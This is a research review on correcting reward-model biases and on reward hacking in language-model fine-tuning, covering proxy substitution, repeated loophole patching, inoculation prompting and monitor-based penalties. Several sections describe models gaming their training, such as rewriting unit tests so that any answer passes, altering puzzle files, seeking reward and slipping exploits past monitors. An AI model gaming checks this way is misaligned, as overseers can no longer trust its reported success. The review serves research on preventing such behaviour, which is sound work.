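The appendix to *Reward Bias Substitution* derives a formula for how far another feature moves. Suppose the reward adds up its features, and each feature is normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with a standard deviation of 1. Removing a weight of *a* from one feature changes the average of another by

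−ρa/β

where ρ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers. The other feature's own weight doesn't appear in the formula.

For example, suppose the reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.3). With β = 1, training moves the averages by these numbers of standard deviations from the starting model:

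| Weight on length | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 0 (corrected) | −0.15 | +0.50 |
| −1 (overcorrected) | −1.15 | +0.80 |

Removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.30, although the reward for confidence has not changed. This is unmasking, since the reward for length had encouraged long, hedged answers, which partly cancelled the reward for confidence. An excessive length penalty raises confidence by another 0.30, because it favors short answers, which tend to sound confident.

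Even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores, the correction would still raise confidence by 0.30, as a side effect of shorter answers. So a rise in a feature after a correction does not show that the reward model rewards that feature.

The formula gives a different forecast from the conditioning rule. Salience plays no part in the formula, and the proxy that rises most is the one most negatively correlated with the feature the designer removed. That proxy may not have the most influence afterwards. If formatting had a weight of +2 and no correlation with length or confidence, its weight would stay at +2 and remain far above the weight on confidence.

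When the reward is not linear, the correction can also depend on the audit data. In one example, the score includes both a feature and its square. Audit data centred on zero give the feature a weight of 1, while data centred on −1.5 give it a weight of about −1.4, because the score falls as the feature increases there. Subtracting this negative weight rewards the feature more instead of less. With the same reward model and starting model, the first correction lowered true quality and the second raised it.

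### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

The experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the frozen reward model. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each group had four answers, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of requests.

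The researchers subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the highest setting, a 200-token answer lost 16 points. They trained four models at each setting for 600 steps, each from a different random seed.

Afterwards, the models answered factual questions from TriviaQA in their own words and gave a probability that each answer was right. They also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the models' answers and recorded how often the models abandoned a correct one.

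| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, length and TriviaQA accuracy fell and confidence rose, all by statistically significant amounts. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Sycophancy did not measurably change. The models trained without a penalty were about as confident and accurate as the starting model, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

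The researchers classify this as harmful bias substitution, with confidence replacing length as the proxy. But overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43 mostly because accuracy fell. Higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of the increase. Without that rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection, provided no other proxy had changed. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because accuracy at λ = 8 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

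The larger penalty may have done more than remove the length bias. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the starting model's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to be clear with four seeds. At λ = 8, the harm was clear and answers became shorter than the starting model's. This fits the Rescorla–Wagner prediction that too large a penalty makes brevity a proxy. The researchers chose the penalties by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length, so the experiment does not show what an exact correction would have done.

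### Why confidence rose and sycophancy did not

The researchers suggest that shorter answers leave out hedges, and that the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores. Other studies support this explanation, finding that language models can add qualifications and elaboration when they are uncertain, which makes their answers longer, and that reward models score confident wording higher. However, the researchers did not measure hedging in the answers or test whether the reward model scored the more confident ones higher. They propose regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, controlling for length.

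A simpler explanation is that the length penalty removed the hedges directly, and the reward model's lower scores for hedged answers had little to do with it. Training with the length penalty alone would help to test this. If confidence rose by as much, those lower scores would not be needed to explain the rise.

A ranking by salience might also put confidence ahead of sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction in a reward model's internal activity captures much of its response to hedging, but not its response to agreement with the user. Hedging is therefore the simpler feature, at least for the reward model. Nobody has measured how quickly the language model could learn to be more confident or more sycophantic, which would be closer to salience in the conditioning sense.

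If correlation alone determined the outcome, one might have expected sycophancy to rise too. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty should therefore favour endorsement. But the link depends on how researchers define sycophancy. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, that verdict had no reliable relation to response length. In a separate study, Mohammad Beigi and colleagues found that training a language model to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity increased both.

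The sycophancy test in the length-penalty experiment measured a different behavior: whether a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. The training prompts may have offered little practice at this, since the test requires a second turn in which the user pushes back. The researchers suggest instead that the starting model already gave way so often that there was little room for an increase. That explanation is not very convincing, because the models trained without a penalty abandoned only 58% of their correct answers. The confidence intervals extend about six percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a small change.

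Two other cases suggest that the next proxy is often something that makes answers shorter. Yuchun Miao and colleagues tested the same kind of length penalty with three other language models and a different reward model, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. George Wang and colleagues reweighted preference data to reduce a reward model's stylistic biases. The corrected model favoured short refusals of harmless requests, and its accuracy on one set of safety prompts fell by 44 percentage points. Refusals and answers without hedges both tend to be short, as the correlation formula would predict. But Miao and colleagues did not compare refusals with and without the penalty, and Wang and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected reward.

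A stronger test would track a simple feature unrelated to length. If the reward model favours that feature, salience predicts that it will rise after a length correction, while the correlation formula predicts no change. The formula also predicts that if removing a reward for length makes answers more confident, removing a reward for confidence should make them longer.

### Biases that lie along one direction

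Fein and colleagues corrected biases inside the reward model instead of adjusting its final score. For hedging, they averaged the model's internal activity on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure" and on the same answers without a hedge. They took the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging and erased it as in iterative nullspace projection, completely or in part.

The experiments covered five reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which was also used in the length-penalty experiment. Adding a hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly. Removing a direction for length also reduced the length bias, and three models became less sensitive to an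 answer's position in a list.

The right amount of correction differed between models. For each correct answer, the researchers checked which confidence label (low, medium or high) the reward model preferred, and how well this preference correlated with the model's accuracy. In one Skywork model, completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. The directions evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

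Sycophancy was hard to correct this way. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as making the models less likely to prefer agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to correction. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

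The corrections did little harm to general accuracy. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after all three corrections together. Fein and colleagues aimed only to rule out a loss of five points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

The length correction also helped when reward models chose the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five models chose better answers. For the fifth, from the Allen Institute, the answer chosen after correction won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original choice, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. On grade-school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the oldest and weakest reward model. The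 two papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

### When a correction reverses the bias

The developers of the four newer reward models had already curated their training data to reduce length bias. Fein and colleagues tested these models for length bias with mathematics problems that each had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the padded ones 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

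The oldest model favoured padding, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a padded correct one. This reversal resembles conditioned inhibition. Removing the length direction reduced both biases.

But a reward model's length bias can vary with the kind of prompt. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padding in the mathematics problems, yet on RewardBench2 its scores correlated positively with answer length (0.27). Removing the length direction raised that correlation slightly, to 0.31. A correction that removes the bias on one kind of prompt can therefore increase it on another.

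Shinoda and colleagues found a more extreme reversal when they applied Huang and colleagues' length correction to the reward model FsfairX. They tested it on RM-Bench, which includes easy pairs, where the better answer has the more attractive style, and hard pairs, where the worse answer does. The correction lowered the model's accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a designer who looked only at the total would have missed the reversal.

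### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training. None reports enough to establish successful mitigation:

| Works | Evidence about the trained model or its chosen answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | Quality fell in at least one setting |
| 12 | Quality rose, but without enough measurement of other proxies |
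| 13 | The effect of the correction on quality is unknown |

Two of the five failures appeared only when the researchers re-tested the methods themselves. In one of the other three, Bu and colleagues found that balancing answer lengths in the training data produced a language model that won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. This looks more like overcorrection for length than a switch to another proxy, but nobody measured the other proxies.

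The 12 favourable works give substantial evidence that corrections can improve answers. When Wei Shen and colleagues corrected for length, human judges preferred the corrected model's answers to the uncorrected model's in 57.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Kangwen Zhao and colleagues' correction improved a length-adjusted win rate in all seven settings they tested and also made answers shorter. Tianqi Liu and colleagues added training pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt, so that style alone could not identify the better answer. Their length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

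Any of these gains could be a contaminated success, in which another proxy changed but the answers still improved overall. Pragya Srivastava and colleagues came closer than most to ruling this out by measuring refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points after their correction. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained model's answers, so they would have missed a shift like the one in the length-penalty experiment.

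### Correcting several biases at once

Shinoda and colleagues corrected for five features together: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. They identified the neurons in the reward model whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature and held those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

The method avoided the reversal on RM-Bench, partly because it changed little. FsfairX's accuracy on hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0% after the correction, while that of GRM, a smaller reward model, rose from 45.7% to 47.6%.

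The researchers then used the corrected reward models to rank answers and trained two language models on the rankings. The five-feature correction raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points in all four combinations of reward model and language model. In every combination, a plain length penalty raised that rate more but lowered the unadjusted win rate, which the five-feature correction raised in three of the four.

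Correcting for the features together did not reduce every bias. On pairs in which the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both reward models, even though the method was meant to correct for paragraph breaks. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections interfere with one another. If so, correcting for one feature could increase reliance on another, even when the method is meant to correct for both.

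## Penalties, patches and added cues in language model fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a proxy is often something the learner does, so training can reward it only after the learner has tried it. If a language model never writes a certain kind of answer, training can't reward that answer, however high the reward would be. In image classification, by contrast, a proxy such as the fence in a photograph of a cow is part of the input whether or not the classifier uses it.

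*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated learner. Reward depended on the hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait had no effect on it. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality, much as confidence rose in the length-penalty experiment, and less common when it correlated negatively. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

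### Why the next exploit is often a familiar one

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its outputs. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, each action has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. On average, one update changes the score of action *i* by

Δθᵢ = ηπᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where θᵢ is the score, η is the learning rate, πᵢ is the action's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. This resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the average reward in place of the prediction and the action's probability in place of salience. If two actions beat the average by the same amount, the one the policy tries ten times as often gains score ten times as fast.

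Suppose a policy chooses exploit A 90% of the time, exploit B 9% of the time and the intended solution, C, 1% of the time. The designer penalises A so that it earns 0. B earns 0.8 and C earns 1, so C is now the best action. With η = 0.1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Updates since the penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 90 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 98.8% | 0.5% |
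| 18,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

C takes about 200 times as long to overtake B as B takes to overtake A. For most of a realistic training run, the penalty has replaced one exploit with another. If B and C had started at 5% each, C would have led from the first update. If B and C had earned the same reward in the original example, C's probability would have fallen from 1% to 0.4% by the time A's had fallen to 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for competing attempts within one strategy, using equations like those biologists use for competing types in a population.

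Sampling puts a rare action at a further disadvantage. If a model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, an action with a probability of 1% appears for only about 15% of prompts. However, a language model uses the same weights for all its outputs, so rewarding one action can also make similar ones more likely. The example omits this effect because its three scores are independent.

### Resurgence

In 1970, Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath taught rats to press a lever for food. They then stopped giving food for that lever and gave it for a second one instead. When they stopped giving food for the second lever too, the rats went back to pressing the first, although it still delivered no food. Psychologists call this return of an earlier response resurgence.

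The three-action policy does something similar. Suppose that after 1,000 updates the designer also cuts B's reward to 0. A's probability rises from 0.8% to almost 5% before C takes over, even though A still earns nothing. This is unmasking, because A's probability rises only as a result of B's score falling and the probabilities having to add up to 1, without any increase in A's own score.

A penalty also loses its effect as an action becomes rare, because the policy seldom takes the action and so is seldom penalized. The action's score then barely changes. This matters most when the intended solution earns no reward. If C also earned 0 and B earned −1, A would end up with more than 95% of the probability, just because the policy had taken it slightly more often than C.

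### A retreat from exploitation, then a return

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a related pattern in two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They could also rewrite the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested this.

For roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests still rejected their wrong answers. They then tried to solve the problems, which were of medium or high difficulty, but seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that they accepted any answer. All five runs of each model went through the same three phases.

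Wu and Tang attribute the return to exploitation to scarce legitimate reward, and they tested this by varying how much was available. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to exploitation, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and both models returned to exploitation sooner when the limit was lower.

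This isn't quite resurgence, because the first strategy had never earned much reward and the one that came back was different. Wu and Tang suggest that attempting honest solutions taught the models what a passing answer looks like. It may also be that the more effective rewrite was present but rare from the start, and took time to become common. Counting how often it appeared in the first 25 steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

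Since the early exploit failed by itself, the rebound does not show what a penalty would do. Wu and Tang tested penalties separately. One used another language model to judge whether an attempt looked like cheating. The other used a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished sentences about taking shortcuts from matched sentences about doing a task properly:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama: exploits | Llama: problems solved |
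|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rewrite tests, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Wu and Tang measured problem-solving when the models had no access to the tests, so the gains are real. The shortcut penalty recovered most of the ability that exploitation had displaced, which suggests that the models didn't just move to another exploit. The penalty applied only to attempts that scored above average on the shortcut direction. Wu and Tang chose this one-sided form so that the models would not earn extra reward for lowering their score. Such a reward would create the same problem as a length penalty that turns brevity into a proxy.

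### A hundred rounds of patching

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly closed loopholes to see whether a model would run out of them. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them from real regulations with later amendments removed. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed plans in words, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. After each iteration, the researchers turned every successful loophole into a written rule and added it to the prompt, and any plan that broke one of these rules received no reward.

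In runs of ten iterations, the trained model found loopholes matching 61% of the real amendments. An untrained copy that saw its own growing list of rules found 43%, so the changes to the model's weights mattered as well as the information in the prompt. Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 iterations for five sets of rules:

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score |
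|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The best scores mostly came early, so patching did reduce the gains from exploitation. But the model found loopholes throughout, and many of the later ones used the same mechanisms as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact.

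The 65 airline loopholes are therefore not 65 separate proxies, just as the number of rounds in iterative nullspace projection is not the number of remaining cues. If a patch doesn't address the mechanism behind a loophole, the closest variant still earns reward. That variant is the easiest for the model to find next, because the model already produces similar plans.

The reward encouraged the model to keep searching even after it found something that worked, because a plan that followed the rules earned a bonus for beating the best score so far. Ordinary training doesn't usually include such a bonus, so it might produce fewer successive exploits.

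When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. They also tested several ways of restraining training, using three sets of rules. The most effective was making the model's choices less random, which lowered the share of amendments it matched from 70% to 57%. Making its choices more random raised the share to 80%. Three sets of rules are too few to give precise figures, but the direction is what one would expect if a model has to try an exploit before training can reinforce it.

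### When a penalty works

A penalty worked in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an environment built around a number puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing a test. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by altering either file. The researchers could check every answer against the original puzzle, so they knew the true success rate as well as the reward.

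Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model cheated more than 96% of the time. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for passing the test without solving the puzzle. Cheating fell below 20%, and true performance recovered and kept improving.

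The model had no unpenalised exploit to turn to, because cheating in this environment always required altering a file, and comparing the files with the originals would detect the change.

The puzzles were also within the model's ability. An honest attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while cheating earns 1 minus the penalty. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average only if they succeed more than 75% of the time with a penalty of 0.25, or more than 25% of the time with a penalty of 0.75. The larger penalties did work better, and the model's success rate reached about 78% in the best condition. Wu and Tang's models solved far fewer problems, so a mild penalty would have left cheating with the higher average reward.

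Penalties can fail when detection is incomplete. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes environments in which penalising the exploits that a monitor flagged led models to exploit the reward in ways the monitor missed. In the three-action example, this corresponds to the learner switching to B after A is penalised.

Khalifa and colleagues also found evidence that a model's earlier behaviour influences which exploit it adopts. The model that had seen cheating solutions almost always altered the test. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had seen none and learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone. When it cheated, it always altered the puzzle. Model size could explain some of this difference.

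A better-controlled experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. All three models began to cheat later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, eventually cheated about 80% of the time in all three conditions, while the other two ended at lower rates with the 5% share. Removing every cheating example from the original data kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This condition also had the best true performance, even though the loophole was still open.

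A penalty on one exploit may even weaken others. Khalifa and colleagues tested the penalised models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems where the typical exploit was to copy answers from the visible tests rather than alter a file. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% in the largest reduction. This is the opposite of substitution, and the three-action example cannot explain it because its scores are independent.

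### Strategies that work everywhere

Shared weights also allow a model to learn a general strategy, such as working out what the grader will reward and then doing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this strategy, called reward-seeking, from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A language model that solves a task honestly only because it expects a grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

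Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that making training more varied without changing the total compute favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 tasks. Only ten updates can reinforce a trick that works in a single task, but all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that works in every task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough task variety allows reward-seeking to dominate even when it starts very rare. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the boundary for dominance is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

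Varied training should favour honest general skills as well as reward-seeking. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, for example, is also useful in many environments. The outcome depends on how quickly the model can learn such skills.

Repeated patching might have the same effect as training on varied tasks, except that the changes happen over time instead of across tasks. Each patch stops one exploit from earning reward, but a habit of looking for whatever currently earns reward still works after every patch. If a designer patches ten exploits in turn, each might earn reward for a tenth of the training, while the habit earns reward throughout. The designer could not detect this from a falling count of known exploits, since a reward-seeking model may behave well wherever it expects the designer to check.

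The analogy has a weakness. In varied training, each specific trick competes with the general strategy and gets only a small share of the updates. When patches come in sequence, the current exploit can get almost all the updates until the designer closes it, so a model could learn ten exploits one after another with little pressure to learn anything general. Frequent patches should favour the general strategy more than occasional ones, because they leave less time to learn each exploit.

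The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. Models they trained on the historical regulations, with repeated patching, later found more loopholes in invented sets of rules than models trained directly on the invented rules, the best by more than 15 percentage points. Something general had transferred, but it could as easily have been skill at planning within rules as a habit of seeking reward. The historical regulations were also more varied than the invented ones. A fair test would be to train two models on the same rules for equally long, patch the loopholes for only one, and compare both on new rules.

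Exploitation can spread without patching. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% after training in a single unpatched environment. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 what their grader would reward and what someone else, such as the user, wanted, and versions from later in training sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

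### Adding a cue instead of removing one

Inoculation prompting does the opposite of the manipulations described so far. During training, the designer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. The designer hopes the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

Overshadowing would predict this. Suppose the instruction has a salience of 0.30 and the rest of the prompt 0.10. If both start at zero strength and are trained together, the instruction gains 0.75 of the total strength and the rest of the prompt gains 0.25. Trained without the instruction, the rest of the prompt would have gained all of it.

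Blocking may be a closer comparison than overshadowing, because a language model already tends to follow instructions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that an instruction to comply with harmful requests raised a model's compliance from 0% to 76.1% before any fine-tuning. If we treat that rate as a strength of about 0.76, only 0.24 remains to be learned, and the rest of the prompt gains a quarter of that remainder, or 0.06. An instruction that had no effect on the model before training would give only the weaker protection of overshadowing.

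In practice the results vary. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once Khalifa and colleagues withdrew the instruction, although true performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. Zhao and colleagues were less successful. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could exploit, then measured exploitation under four different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request:

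| Training | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" prompt | Prompt forbidding exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% |

The inoculated models also varied widely, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 percentage points, and lost most of the accuracy gained from ordinary training.

Reinforcement learning may weaken inoculation because the instruction has two opposing effects. It ties the behaviour partly to the instruction, as overshadowing predicts, but it also makes the model produce the behaviour more often, which gives training more to reinforce. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples fix how often the behaviour occurs, so only the first effect remains. This explanation does not account for inoculation's success in *Countdown-Code*, which also used reinforcement learning, but that model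 had already learned to cheat from examples, so the instruction may have done little to make it cheat more often.

### What makes an added cue effective

An added cue is better at keeping a learned behaviour tied to it if the cue is unlike the model's usual context. Zhao and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. To study when this happens, they fine-tuned 120 models using two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Before training, they measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Behaviours stayed more closely tied to training prompts that caused larger shifts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

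In conditioning terms, this distance looks like a measure of the prompt's salience, and researchers can measure it before training. It also explains why adding just any fixed cue isn't enough. After fine-tuning on exploits with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" in every training example, Qwen3-4B exploited tests 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others, so the prompt had gained no separate control over the behaviour.

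Zhao and colleagues also looked for where the fine-tuned models stored the association. They replaced activity at certain input positions with activity from the model before fine-tuning. Replacing activity at the prompt's positions tended to remove more of a behaviour that had stayed tied to its prompt, while replacing activity at the markers that open every answer had more effect on a behaviour that had spread. This is what one would expect if the behaviour had become associated partly with the prompt and partly with the shared context.

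A model first learned to exploit tests with no system prompt, then received the same training under a distinctive prompt. The first stage reduced the difference in exploitation between that prompt and others from 51.0 to 5.8 percentage points. Blocking predicts this, because the shared context already produced the behaviour, leaving the model little to learn about the new prompt.

But blocking doesn't explain all of it. Training a model to mention goblins also made sycophancy spread more widely when the model learned it later under another prompt. The difference in sycophancy between prompts fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, although the two behaviours are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues found that the first round of training had moved internal activity for other prompts closer to the model's default. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, salience is fixed, so learning about one outcome cannot make a cue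 less distinctive for another.

Zhao and colleagues' alternative to inoculation penalises any change in how the model responds without a system prompt, but allows changes under the training prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, this kept exploitation high under the training prompt (74.2%) but reduced it elsewhere from 69.5% to 10.7%. In reinforcement learning, it cut exploitation to at most 0.2% under all four prompts, including the one used in training, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. They suggest that the method made the model less likely to try exploits, so training had few to reward.

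GRAFT, the method introduced in Cloud's paper, puts the behaviour in a removable part of the model instead of in the prompt. When a monitor flags an exploit, training changes only a set of extra parameters, which the designer deletes afterwards. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting them can also stop exploits that the monitor missed. Overshadowing may explain this. While the extra parameters are present, they already produce the exploit and earn its reward, so the rest of the model has less to learn from the unflagged cases. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work against exploits that look nothing like the flagged ones.
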